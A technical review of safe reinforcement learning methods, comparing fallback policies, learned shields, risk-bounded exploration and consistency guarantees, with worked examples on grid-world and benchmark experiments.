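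Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then follows the safe policy to the end. It goes ahead only if

cost so far + γᵗ × pessimistic future cost < d

where γ is the discount factor and t is the number of steps taken. Otherwise it hands over to the safe policy, which stays in control for the rest of the episode.

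Suppose the budget is 10 and there is no discounting. The agent has incurred a cost of 3, and the proposed action followed by the safe policy would cost at most 6 more. The total is 9, so the agent takes the action, which costs 1 and brings the incurred cost to 4. The next proposed action has a future cost of 6.5, for a total of 10.5, so the safe policy takes over instead. It should cost about 5 from here, for a total of 9. This fits the budget because the last test the agent passed already included the cost of following the safe policy.

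The pessimistic estimate comes from a learned model of the environment, with a penalty at each step in proportion to the model's uncertainty. The penalty per unit of uncertainty stays fixed, so SOOPER belongs with the methods that hold confidence fixed. As data accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks and the agent has to hand over to the safe policy less often. The agent does its riskier experimenting inside the learned model. A simulated run ends as soon as the safe policy would take over, with a final reward equal to a low estimate of what that policy would earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid handing over when it can safely do better.

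Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. They assume that the fallback policy is safe under every model the agent initially considers plausible, and that the true environment stays within the model's error bounds. They also assume random noise of a known form and limits on how abruptly the environment can vary.

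The theorem does not seem to hold when harm is rare and sudden. For example, suppose a robot walking along a ledge has a 5% chance of falling at each step. A fall costs 1 and ends the danger, and the safe policy is to step away from the edge, which carries no risk. With a budget of 0.1, every step along the ledge passes the test, because a robot that has not fallen has incurred no cost. After ten steps, the robot has a 40% chance of having fallen, and the expected cost is about 0.25 even with a discount factor of 0.9. The proof bounds the cost of switching at a given step, but does not account for how the robot's luck affects when it switches. The rule counts the harm the agent has suffered, whereas Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield counts the risk it has taken. This difference matters much less if costs build up in small, steady amounts.

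On five simulated tasks where the dynamics differed from those used to train the safe policy, SOOPER stayed within its cost limit throughout learning and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so. Wendl and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five runs, the car's average reward roughly doubled compared with the original policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit.

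| Fallback | What the designer must supply | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Action with the least estimated risk (RCRL) | A prior, and sensors that show nearby unsafe states | Nothing beyond choosing the safest-looking action |
| Any action close to the safest (probabilistic shield) | A model with transition probabilities | The risk of each step, relative to the safest action |
| Known safe policy (SOOPER) | The policy, and a bound on how wrong the initial model is | The expected cost of the episode, if costs build up gradually |

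A safe policy has to work from any state where the agent might hand over control. On the bridge grid, staying put would not be a safe policy, because a robot beside a deadly square has a 1% chance of sliding into it at every step. The policy would have to take the robot back to open ground and keep it there.

### A shield rebuilt from the agent's own counts

Jansen and colleagues had to learn their model before the shield could protect the agent. Brorholt and colleagues instead build the shield while the agent learns. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible and which states are unsafe, but not the transition probabilities. Every u episodes, the method turns the agent's transition counts into an interval MDP and computes a new shield from it. Between updates, the agent learns by Q-learning under the current shield and continues to count transitions.

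Their shield allows any action that keeps the risk over the next h steps at or below 5%, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. If no action meets this limit, it allows every action whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. By default, h is 100, u is 1,000, and the intervals come from the linear updating rule, LUI, which has no fixed confidence level.

If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper end of that interval and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower end and allows it. With experience, a robust shield tends to relax as the upper ends come down, while an optimistic shield allows almost everything at first and tightens as the agent learns what is dangerous.

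The first robust shield, built with no data, may block very little, although Brorholt and colleagues describe it as the most conservative. When the intervals are so wide that they include near-certain harm for almost any action, all the actions are within a point of the safest, so the fallback allows them all. The results fit this explanation, since the agent's reward dropped in three of the environments at the first update, when the shield began to distinguish between actions.

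To explore, the agent also has a 5% chance at each step of picking at random from all the actions, including those the shield blocks. In a 20-step episode, it has a 64% chance of making at least one such random choice, so the shield can't guarantee safety during training. Brorholt and colleagues accept this because a robust shield can't distinguish a known dangerous action from one the agent has hardly tried. When they restricted random choices to allowed actions, the agent generally stopped exploring once it had one acceptable route, and in two environments it missed better ones.

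RCRL lowers C(n) to solve the same problem. Unlike choosing at random, this cannot lead the agent to pick an action it already knows to be deadly.

### Five environments

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations in five environments and ran each configuration 100 times:

- In "aircraft", a plane has to avoid another plane that changes altitude at random.
- In "antlion", an ant has to get around a predator and may slip towards it.
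- In "sinkholes", the agent can choose among several goals on ground with holes.
- In "crossroads", it chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long.
- In "gravity", it visits checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in, and it can leave early through an exit.

The experiments compared the method with an unshielded learner that received a penalty for each violation and with an "oracle" learner whose shield used the true probabilities. In most environments, the rebuilt shield led to about as many violations during training as the oracle's. The unshielded learner was generally less safe, especially in crossroads and gravity, where frequent rewards outweighed even a heavy penalty.

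Most of the model's improvement came at the first update. After one or two updates, LUI-based shields usually found actions that met the 5% limit and seldom needed the fallback. The exception was the aircraft environment, where the agent had to learn how a moving opponent behaves. Robust intervals based on Hoeffding's bound sometimes remained too wide in other environments too.

### Why robust shields were not always safer

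In aircraft, the final policy under the default robust shield was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit, and Brorholt and colleagues found that optimistic shields could produce safer policies. They attribute this to the agent finding a profitable but imperfect route early and visiting it often, which narrows the intervals there. Other routes keep wide intervals with high upper ends, so the shield keeps the agent on the familiar route.

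Suppose the familiar route has a true risk of 8%, with an interval from 7% to 9%, and a safer route has a true risk of 4%, with an interval from 0% to 30%. Neither route's upper bound meets the 5% limit. The fallback compares the upper bounds, 9% and 30%, and allows only the familiar route. An optimistic shield compares the lower bounds, 7% and 0%, blocks the familiar route and sends the agent to the safer one, where it can learn that the risk is 4%.

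A wide interval shows that the agent lacks data, but a robust fallback treats it as evidence of danger. This is reasonable for a single decision, since the unfamiliar route might have a risk of 30%. It becomes a drawback when the agent faces the same decision thousands of times and can tolerate a few accidents to learn the route's actual risk. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that future methods could start with an optimistic shield and gradually raise the safety standard. This reverses RCRL's schedule and would concentrate the accidents at the beginning, so it suits an agent that can restart after each one.

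### How often to rebuild the shield

More frequent updates use new data sooner, but they did not reliably produce better policies. The table gives the final policy's average reward and its share of unsafe episodes with the default robust shield.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94, 12.9% | −10.74, 9.7% | −2.32, 0.0% |
| 500 | 14.99, 10.5% | −10.46, 11.0% | 2.95, 1.9% |
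| 1,000 | 14.89, 8.3% | 5.27, 4.5% | 8.27, 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 14.72, 7.0% | 6.06, 4.0% | 12.92, 8.2% |

In gravity, waiting longer between updates raised the reward but made the final policy less safe. The policy from the most frequent updates was perfectly safe but had a negative reward, so the penalties for moving must have outweighed any reward from checkpoints. In aircraft, waiting longer made the policy safer and hardly changed the reward, and in antlion it improved both.

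A likely reason is that the delay also determines how long the first, nearly empty shield stays in place. With u at 250, the agent explores fairly freely for only 250 episodes before the shield restricts it to the routes it has found, compared with 2,000 episodes when u is 2,000. With more exploration, the agent can find a safer route, as in antlion, or a riskier one with a higher reward, as in gravity. These figures cover only the final policies, not the additional accidents during the longer first stage.

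RCRL recalculates its risk estimates at every step, which is feasible because it looks only a few steps ahead. Brorholt and colleagues have to recompute a shield for the whole environment, which takes more computation than any other part of their method.

### How far ahead to look

The lookahead h had its clearest effect in crossroads. With any lookahead from 6 to 75 steps, the agent learned to take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

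The danger on the risky road is probably concentrated near the end. If the risk were the same at every step, a total of 40.1% over 100 steps would mean about 32% over the first 75, and a shield with a 5% limit would have blocked the road. By the time a shorter lookahead detects the danger, the agent is already committed to the road.

In gravity, where the danger is more spread out, a longer lookahead made the agent safer by degrees.

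| Lookahead (steps) | Reward in gravity | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Lengthening the lookahead here had much the same effect as lowering the risk limit. In the aircraft task, the results stopped changing once the lookahead reached 25 steps, because every episode ends after 20.

Brorholt and colleagues can look 100 steps ahead only because they know every possible transition and every unsafe state in advance. An RCRL agent that sees two steps ahead would miss a danger farther away.

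## What the consistency theorems prove and what they assume

Mitta and colleagues prove that RCRL's risk estimates converge to the true risks as data accumulate. This does not prove that the agent is safe. A theorem about a learning agent can establish at least four different things, and this one establishes only two.

### Four kinds of guarantee

| Guarantee | What it means for an action with a true risk of 1% |
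|---|---|
| Consistency | The estimated risk approaches 1% as the number of trials grows without limit |
| Asymptotic normality | After enough trials, the error in the estimate, divided by its standard deviation, follows a bell curve |
| PAC guarantee | After a stated number of trials, an upper bound on the risk is at least 1% with a stated probability |
| Safety throughout learning | The agent's total chance of harm stays below a stated level from its first step |

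Suppose an estimator reported a risk of 0% for the first million trials, whatever happened, and the observed rate after that. It would still be consistent and asymptotically normal, because both properties concern only the limit of infinitely many trials. A PAC guarantee would exclude this estimator, but it places no restriction on how the agent collects the data. An agent can get a valid bound on an action's risk by repeating the action, even if it causes a dozen accidents in the process. Conversely, a robot can stay safe by never leaving open ground, but it then learns nothing about the bridge.

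If the Q-learning robot that entered deadly squares 990 times had also kept transition counts, its estimates would have converged with enough data, just as RCRL's do.

### Theorem 3.1 and its proof

Mitta and colleagues assume, as the convergence proof for Q-learning does, that the agent takes every action in every reachable state infinitely often. Let r be the agent's estimate of an action's m-step risk, R the true risk, and σ the standard deviation the agent computes from its Taylor expansion. Theorem 3.1 is

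(r − R) / σ → N(0, 1) in distribution

where N(0, 1) is the normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since σ shrinks to zero as data accumulate, r also converges to R. The theorem therefore gives consistency and asymptotic normality.

The proof replaces the agent's real experience with a tidier experiment, in which it observes n independent outcomes of every state-action pair. Let t_j be the true chance that an action leads to state j, and X_j the fraction of the n outcomes that did. By the central limit theorem, √n(X − t) approaches a normal distribution. For outcomes of the same action in the same state, its covariances are

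t_j(1 − t_j) if j = k

−t_j t_k if j ≠ k

and outcomes of different state-action pairs have a covariance of zero. Mitta and colleagues print only the second formula and apply it to both cases, which would give every outcome a negative variance. This looks like a slip that does not damage the proof. The algorithm's own covariance formula handles both cases correctly, and so does the general expression they use to show that the variance is positive. Zhu, Dong and Lam (2019), in *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, print both cases.

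The next step, the delta method, carries this result over from the transition probabilities to the risk. The risk is a polynomial in those probabilities, and close to the true values a polynomial is almost a straight line. A linear function of normally distributed errors is itself normally distributed. Its variance is τ²/n, where τ² combines the slopes and covariances in the same way as RCRL's variance formula. In the earlier two-step example, the risk was u + vq. If the true values are u = 5%, v = 20% and q = 10%, then

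τ² = 0.0475 + 0.0016 − 0.0020 + 0.0036 = 0.0507

With 1,000 outcomes of each move, the estimated risk would have a standard deviation of 0.71 percentage points. The misprinted covariances would make τ² equal −0.0053, but a variance cannot be negative.

The agent's estimates also include its prior. It estimates t_j as (α_j + nX_j)/(n + α₀), which differs from X_j by at most α₀/(n + α₀). This difference shrinks as 1/n, while the sampling error shrinks only as 1/√n, so the prior eventually stops mattering, though this can take many trials. For example, RCRL's uninformative prior assigns a 20% chance to a slip whose true probability is 1%. After 100 trials, the prior still raises the estimate by 0.9 percentage points on average, about as much as the sampling error's standard deviation. After 10,000 trials, the shift is about a tenth of the standard deviation.

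Slutsky's theorem completes the proof. If one random quantity approaches a normal distribution and another approaches a constant, their sum or product has the same limit as if the second were that constant. Mitta and colleagues use this first to replace the raw frequencies with the estimates that include the prior, and then to replace the unknown τ/√n with σ, which the agent can compute.

### The safety test blocks the visits the theorem needs

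The theorem assumes infinitely many visits to every reachable state-action pair, but RCRL's safety test is designed to prevent some of those visits. For example, a robot with the uninformative prior beside one deadly square estimates that each untried action has a risk of at least 20%. If the risk limit is 1% and some other action passes the safety test, the robot never takes the untried ones, however low C(n) falls. Their estimated first-step risk therefore stays at 20%, even where the true risk is 1%.

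The assumption is more plausible for actions that stay allowed. The softmax rule gives every allowed action some chance, so a robot that keeps returning to a square will take each of these actions there infinitely often. It is reasonable to expect convergence on this smaller set of actions, though the theorem doesn't state this.

An agent that underestimates a risk takes the action, has accidents and corrects the estimate, but one that overestimates a risk may never collect the data needed to correct it. The errors that remain are therefore mostly overestimates. Mitta and colleagues observed a robot that stopped trying alternatives at one square, and they accept that an agent with any safety guarantee may be unable to explore the whole state space. Such an agent doesn't meet the assumption of their theorem.

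### Uneven data that the agent chose itself

The proof also assumes the same number of independent outcomes for every state-action pair, while a real robot might move up 5,000 times from one square and twice from another. Consistency doesn't require equal counts, because the Markov property makes the outcomes of an action in a given state independent draws whenever they occur. The observed frequencies for each pair therefore converge as long as that pair's count keeps growing.

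Normality is harder to preserve. Zhu and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for estimated rewards when visits are uneven. Each state-action pair's contribution to the variance is divided by w, the long-run fraction of steps the agent spends on it. A pair visited once in a million steps contributes 500 times as much variance as an otherwise identical pair visited once in 2,000. RCRL's σ already reflects this because it uses each pair's own count. But Zhu and colleagues assume that every w is positive and that the exploration policy is fixed in advance. An RCRL agent changes its policy in response to what happens and may abandon some actions.

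Choosing data this way can bias even a simple average. Suppose an action has a true risk of 10%, and an agent tries it once. If there is an accident, the agent never tries it again. Otherwise, it tries once more and stops. The observed rate of harm is 100% with probability 10%, 50% with probability 9%, and zero otherwise, which averages to 14.5%. This average is too high because the agent stops collecting data when a bad first result makes the action look worse than it is. Among the agents that went on to a second trial, the average observed rate is only 5%. An agent that judged by the observed rate alone would overestimate the risk of actions it gave up on and underestimate the risk of those it continued with.

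*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves a general result for rewards: if good early results lead to more trials of an option, its average observed reward is too low. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) calculates the size of this bias for UCB1 and related algorithms. When several options tie for best, the bias for each of them, measured in standard errors, shrinks only as 1/√(ln T), where T is the total number of choices. Going from 1,000 choices to a million reduces it by 29%. For an option clearly worse than the best, the bias is much smaller than the standard error.

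RCRL's safety test is one-sided, and Wang and colleagues find that this bias harms one-sided tests. In a two-sided test, the main errors cancel. If an agent favoured actions that looked safe, the bias would make it underestimate their safety, so the test would tend to reject too many actions. But RCRL favours high rewards among the allowed actions and uses softmax instead of UCB1, so its bias may differ in size or direction.

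The usual condition for a normal limit when an agent chooses its own data is stability, which Lai and Wei introduced in 1982. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) explains that stability requires each action's count to concentrate around a number that doesn't depend on the random outcomes. The condition works because, as *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) shows, the standardised error is a sum of random shocks divided by the square root of the count, and the central limit theorem for such sums applies if the count behaves like a fixed number. An RCRL agent can easily violate this condition. If a lucky first move makes it settle on "left", the count for "left" may reach thousands in one run and stay at zero in the next.

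Bayesian beliefs are less sensitive to how the agent chose its data. Du, Nair and Janson (2025), in *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data*, point out that the rule for choosing actions depends on the unknown quantities only through past data, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule. An RCRL agent can therefore update its counts in the ordinary way, and its required confidence is still a probability given the prior and the data.

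Du and colleagues prove that, when an agent chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of options, the posterior approaches a normal curve centred on the observed average if the number of times each option is tried grows without limit. The prior then stops mattering, whether or not these counts are stable. But if they aren't stable, a 95% interval from this posterior may contain the true value less than 95% of the time. Efficient algorithms also try poor options only about log T times in T rounds, so the influence of a bad prior on those options may fade extremely slowly.

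### Ties, zero risks and rare hazards

Even with equal, independent samples, the risk estimate can have a non-normal limit if several later actions are equally safe. Next to a single deadly square on the bridge grid, each of the four actions that don't head for it has a 1% risk over the next step. RCRL uses the lowest of the four estimates. With equally large samples, each estimate is too low about half the time, so the lowest is too low with probability of about 15/16, or 94%. On average, it is about one standard deviation below the true risk. Zhu and colleagues prove that ties for the best action can produce a similar non-normal limit for estimated rewards. The risk estimate is still consistent because the standard deviation shrinks to zero, but with finite samples the agent systematically underestimates the risk of its safest actions.

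Theorem 3.1 also excludes true risks of exactly 0 or 1, where τ can be zero and the proof would divide by it. Mitta and colleagues call these cases irrelevant to how an agent manages risk, but a risk of zero matters to an agent that has yet to discover it. The theorem's conclusion fails in that case. For an action that never causes harm, an agent with a uniform prior has an estimate of 1/(n+2) and a standard deviation of almost the same size. The estimate still converges to zero, but the standardised error approaches 1 in every run, so its distribution does not approach a bell curve.

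The normal approximation also stays inaccurate for many trials when the risk is very small. After 98 safe trials, the same agent has an estimated risk of 1% with a standard deviation of 0.99 points. A normal curve with these values assigns 16% probability to negative risks and only 0.12% to risks above 4%, compared with 1.8% under the agent's actual posterior.

More safe trials don't make the normal approximation accurate, because the shape of the distribution depends mainly on the expected number of accidents. The skewness (lopsidedness) of an accident count's distribution is roughly one over the square root of that expected number. Reducing it to about 0.3 requires ten expected accidents, which takes 1,000 trials at a risk of 1% per trial and 10,000 at 0.1%. If the agent can't continue after its first accident, it will probably never collect enough data for the approximation to be accurate.

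RCRL sets its margin with Cantelli's inequality rather than a normal distribution, so the safety test needs only accurate estimates of the mean and standard deviation.

### What this implies for C(n)

Theorem 3.1 and its proof do not use C(n), so the theorem would also apply to an agent whose C(n) dropped to almost zero on the second visit, as long as the agent still took every action infinitely often.

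Under that same assumption, a constant C also leads to the right decisions eventually, because the margin shrinks to zero with σ.

The exception is an action whose true risk equals the limit. By Theorem 3.1, its chance of passing at a given late check is about the probability that a standard normal variable is below −k. This is 16% for C = 0.5 and roughly 1 in 150,000 for C = 0.95. If C falls to zero, the chance approaches 50%, so the decision keeps changing. This matters little to a designer, because an action exactly at the limit is only just acceptable.

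The margin still vanishes if the required confidence C(n) rises, provided that k grows more slowly than √n. The rule 1 − C(n) = 0.05/√n meets this condition. For an action with an estimated risk of 4%, it gives a margin of 8.8 percentage points after 10,000 trials, 2.8 after a million and 0.9 after a hundred million. The action would eventually meet a 5% limit, but only after tens of millions of trials.

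Consistency therefore allows C(n) to fall but doesn't require it. The case for lowering C depends on actions the agent hasn't tried, for which the theorem's assumption may be false. A falling C(n) lets the agent try some of these actions, which helps produce the visits that the theorem assumes.

### Why an agent that tries everything is eventually destroyed

Suppose an agent tried to make all those visits with nobody to restart it. If one action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving N attempts is 0.99 to the power N, which falls below 1% after 459 attempts. An agent that keeps trying the action is certain to be destroyed eventually, so all its visit counts stay finite. On the bridge grid, the robot can visit every pair without limit only because each new episode puts it back in its corner.

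A low risk limit delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it. At RCRL's strictest setting, 0.33% per decision, a robot that took exactly that risk at every decision would have only an even chance of surviving 210 decisions.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a deeper version of this result by deriving the endless exploration from a performance requirement. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current situation. This requirement is weak in one respect, since an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as possible there. Cohen and colleagues also assume that the true environment offers no way to get close to the maximum reward forever, which they call the No Heaven assumption.

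They first prove that such an agent must keep returning to every course of action that a computer program could carry out, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it stopped trying some course of action after 50 attempts. There is another possible environment that is identical so far but in which the 51st attempt would bring maximum reward forever. The agent could not tell the two apart, so in the second environment it would also stop after 50 attempts and miss that reward forever, which means it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after any number of attempts.

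If one of those courses of action has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, repeated attempts make destruction certain. The agent can avoid this only if it at some point loses every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent in the real world could lose all such opportunities only by losing much of its ability to act. They prove a similar result for agents that approach the best achievable reward only on average over time.

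The argument depends on how many environments the agent must do well in. On the slippery grid, the transition probabilities don't change, so 50 failures are evidence about the 51st attempt. An agent that knew the probabilities were fixed would not have to keep testing whether a deadly square had become good. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that RCRL must fail.

A rational agent can also stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays 0.5. Another pays 0 until an unknown date and 1 afterwards, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If an attempt at step 100 fails, another attempt is worth at most 0.455. An agent that maximises its expected reward therefore stops trying, and it may miss the higher reward. Such an agent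 isn't asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will be destroyed.

### Guarantees that an agent can survive

One response is to limit risk over a fixed number of steps instead of an infinite future. If each decision adds a risk of at most Φ, N decisions carry a total risk of at most NΦ. Keeping the total at or below 1% requires a limit of about 0.045% per decision for a 22-step crossing, and 0.0001% for 10,000 steps. PAC intervals can show from finite data whether an action meets such a limit, but the agent still has to collect the data.

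Another response is to require the agent to explore only what it can reach safely. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* proves such a result for the SafeMDP algorithm. The agent starts in a set of states known to be safe and takes noisy readings of a safety score, which must stay above a threshold. The designer supplies a limit on how quickly the score can change with distance. For example, if the agent is confident that a state's score is at least 8, the threshold is 5, and the score can change by at most 2 per metre, then every state within 1.5 metres is safe. The agent adds a new state only if it can also get there and back through safe states.

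With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state, even while learning, and identifies the whole safely reachable region to a chosen accuracy after finitely many readings. It can do both because it never has to visit the rest of the map. The proof assumes that the agent's moves always go as intended and that safety varies smoothly, so the guarantee doesn't cover slippery ground or unexpected cliffs.

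SafeMDP's margin multiplier also grows as readings accumulate, whereas RCRL's falls. With δ at 5%, the theorem's formula gives a multiplier of more than 360 after 100 readings, even when its measure of how much those readings can reveal is set as low as 1. This is far too cautious in practice. On a simulated patch of Mars, the researchers fixed the multiplier at √2 (about 1.4), which aims for safety at each step separately rather than over the whole run. The rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action, but the theorem doesn't cover that multiplier.

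A mentor can make the dangerous choices on the agent's behalf. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's next few actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of deferring falls to zero. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and may do better. Like C(n), Mentee's deferral rule makes the agent more independent with experience, but it depends on how much the agent still expects to learn rather than on visit counts.

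Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps and earned more than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's guarantee covers only exploration, so when it acts on its own it can still enter a trap that it has wrongly classified as harmless.

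Plaut and colleagues first studied mentors in a problem where avoiding catastrophe is the only goal, and an agent's score is the product of its chances of surviving each step. They later proved that any algorithm that reliably solves this problem also earns nearly as much reward as its mentor, even without restarts and with infinitely many states. The algorithm's average loss per step relative to the mentor and its rate of asking for help both approach zero. The agent must be able to apply what it learned in one state to similar states, which becomes much harder as states have more dimensions. With n dimensions, the bound on total loss over T steps grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). Halving the bound on average loss therefore takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten.

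## How an agent can stay too cautious

When a safety test blocks an action, the agent can't collect the data that could show the action to be safe. The estimated risk stays at its prior value, so the test blocks the action again on the next visit. As a result, an agent can avoid a harmless action for as long as it runs.

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same trap in an agent that learns with neural networks. The agent has to cross a maze by one of two paths. On the short path, a guard occasionally imposes a very high cost, while the long path has a fixed cost within the safety limit. When the guard appeared rarely enough, a risk-averse agent took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the agent overestimating the long path's cost and exploring too little to correct the estimate.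 *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) similarly reports that a method that guaranteed safety from logged data alone tended to avoid new actions, even when the existing recommender system performed badly.

### When a falling C(n) cannot end the block

Lowering C(n) shrinks only the margin, so it cannot unblock an action whose estimated risk is already above the limit. On the bridge grid, whether the estimated risk exceeds the limit depends mostly on the prior.

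Suppose the robot is two squares from a single deadly square, with one clear square in between, and has no experience nearby. If it moves onto the clear square, it can step away but might slip. The two-step risk is the chance of reaching the clear square multiplied by the chance of slipping from there into the deadly one. With any other action, the robot reaches the clear square only by slipping.

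| Prior | Estimated risk of moving closer | Estimated risk of any other action |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 4% | 4% |
| Weak | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Accurate | 0.96% | 0.01% |

With a risk limit of 1%, the uninformative prior blocks every action, even those that lead away from danger. The weak prior blocks only the move towards the deadly square, and the accurate prior blocks nothing once the margin is small enough. No choice of C(n) would change this.

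### Results on the bridge

Mitta and colleagues ran ten agents in each setting and averaged the results. They also repeated the experiment with nine actions, adding the four diagonal moves. If the robot uses up its 400 steps, the episode counts as neither a crossing nor a failure.

| Setting | Episodes | Crossings, 5 actions | Failures, 5 actions | Crossings, 9 actions | Failures, 9 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
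| Uninformative prior, 33% limit | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 | 299.1 | 173.4 |
| Uninformative prior, 1% limit | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 | 348.9 | 523.2 |
| Weak prior, 33% limit | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 | 444.7 | 38.9 |
| Weak prior, 1% limit | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 | 17.6 | 14.5 |
| Accurate prior, 1% limit | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 | 391.7 | 15.4 |
| Accurate prior, 0.33% limit | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 | 430.0 | 2.2 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 | 367.9 | 1,119.2 |

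When agents had five actions, the uninformative prior and the 1% limit produced fewer than 30 crossings in the first 500 episodes, so Mitta and colleagues extended the run to 1,500. Even then, more than half of the ten agents never found a nearly optimal route. A few successful agents must have made most of the crossings, so the average of 506 is probably not typical of any agent.

With the strict limit, these agents also failed more often, in 28% of episodes compared with 11% for agents with the same prior and a 33% limit. This is probably because they spent longer near deadly squares and so had more chances to slip into one. They ran out of time in 38% of episodes, while the agents with the looser limit settled on a good route within about 200 episodes.

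### How a robot came to stand still

One agent with the uninformative prior and the 1% limit visited square (13, 1) far more often than any other square. On its first visit, it could see danger nearby, and every action looked too risky. All five actions tied for the lowest estimated risk under the fallback, so the agent chose one at random, which was "stay".

In the example with a single deadly square two steps away, one successful "stay" lowers that action's estimated risk from 4% to 3.3%. The other four actions remain at 4%, so the fallback chooses "stay" on every later visit. The robot then leaves the square only by slipping, which takes 25 steps on average.

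Further visits don't help. After about 50 repetitions without a slip towards the deadly square, "stay" passes the safety test under the hyperbolic C(n). The agent then no longer uses the fallback, but "stay" is still its only allowed action. C(n) keeps falling without effect, because the untried actions have an estimated risk of 4% even with no margin.

The robot can get past the block by luck. If it slips onto the clear square often enough to learn that it can usually step away from there, the estimated risk of every action at the first square also falls. About 15 safe moves away from the clear square would bring that estimate down to 1%. But the robot slips onto the clear square only once in a hundred steps when it chooses "stay", and the clear square is next to a deadly one.

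### Why the more accurate prior caused more failures

With five actions and a 1% limit, agents with the accurate prior averaged 14.4 failures, compared with 0.5 for agents with the weak prior. The weak prior puts the chance of slipping in a given direction at 6.25% instead of the true 1%, so its agents overestimated the danger of standing beside a deadly square and kept away. Mitta and colleagues' visit maps show that agents with the accurate prior regularly used square (13, 8), which touches a deadly square, while agents with the weak prior moved one square further right before turning upward.

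The limit allowed the accurate agents to move next to a deadly square, which has a true two-step risk of 0.96%, just under 1%. The prior's entry of 96 for the intended direction was barely large enough, since an entry of 91 would have put the estimated risk above the limit. If slips caused all the failures, 14.4 failures imply about 1,440 steps beside a deadly square, or roughly three per episode, while the weak prior's 0.5 failures imply about one such step in ten episodes.

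Overestimating risk can therefore have the same effect as setting a stricter limit, but not reliably. With the accurate prior and a limit of 0.33%, agents crossed more often than agents with the weak prior and settled on a good route within 150 episodes instead of about 300. The ten agents had 11 failures in total, against 5 for the weak prior, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The nine-action results show how unreliable the weak prior is. With a 1% limit, its agents crossed only 17.6 times and ran out of time in almost all the other episodes. Mitta and colleagues suggest that the limit was too low, and the geometry supports this. Near a straight row of deadly squares, diagonal slips give the robot three ways to fall in instead of one. If the weak prior still had an entry of 12 for the intended direction and 1 for each slip, even moving away from the row when two squares from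 it would have an estimated risk of 2.25%. The test would therefore block every action, as it did for the uninformative prior with five actions. Raising the limit to 33% brought the crossings back up to 444.7.

### Whether the comparison with Q-learning is fair

With five actions, Q-learning failed in 66% of its episodes. It made almost no crossings in the first 500 episodes and found a nearly optimal route in only about half of its runs. In Pacman, Mitta and colleagues gave RCRL the uninformative prior and a 33% limit. RCRL won about three quarters of its games, while Q-learning lost all 1,500.

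The comparison between RCRL and Q-learning measures the combined effect of better information and greater caution. RCRL can detect which squares within two steps are deadly, whereas Q-learning has to enter a deadly square to learn that it is deadly. RCRL also starts with a list of the places each action could lead. A fairer comparison would use a Q-learner that had the same sensors and transition counts but tested only the estimated risk, with no margin.

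Counting by episodes also puts Q-learning at a disadvantage, because a robot that falls in after 20 steps collects a twentieth as much data as one that survives for 400. Mitta and colleagues make a related point in RCRL's favour, that agents that avoid early failures see more of the grid in each episode.

The comparisons among RCRL's own settings are fairer because all of those agents could see equally far. Seeing danger wasn't enough to make them learn quickly, since the agents with both the uninformative prior and the 1% limit still appeared to learn more slowly than Q-learning.

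### Signs that caution is stuck

An agent normally uses the fallback often in unfamiliar states, but it should do so less as it gathers data. If it still relies on the fallback after hundreds of visits to a state, more visits probably won't help. An agent can also stop relying on the fallback and still be stuck, as would happen at square (13, 1) once "stay" passed the test.

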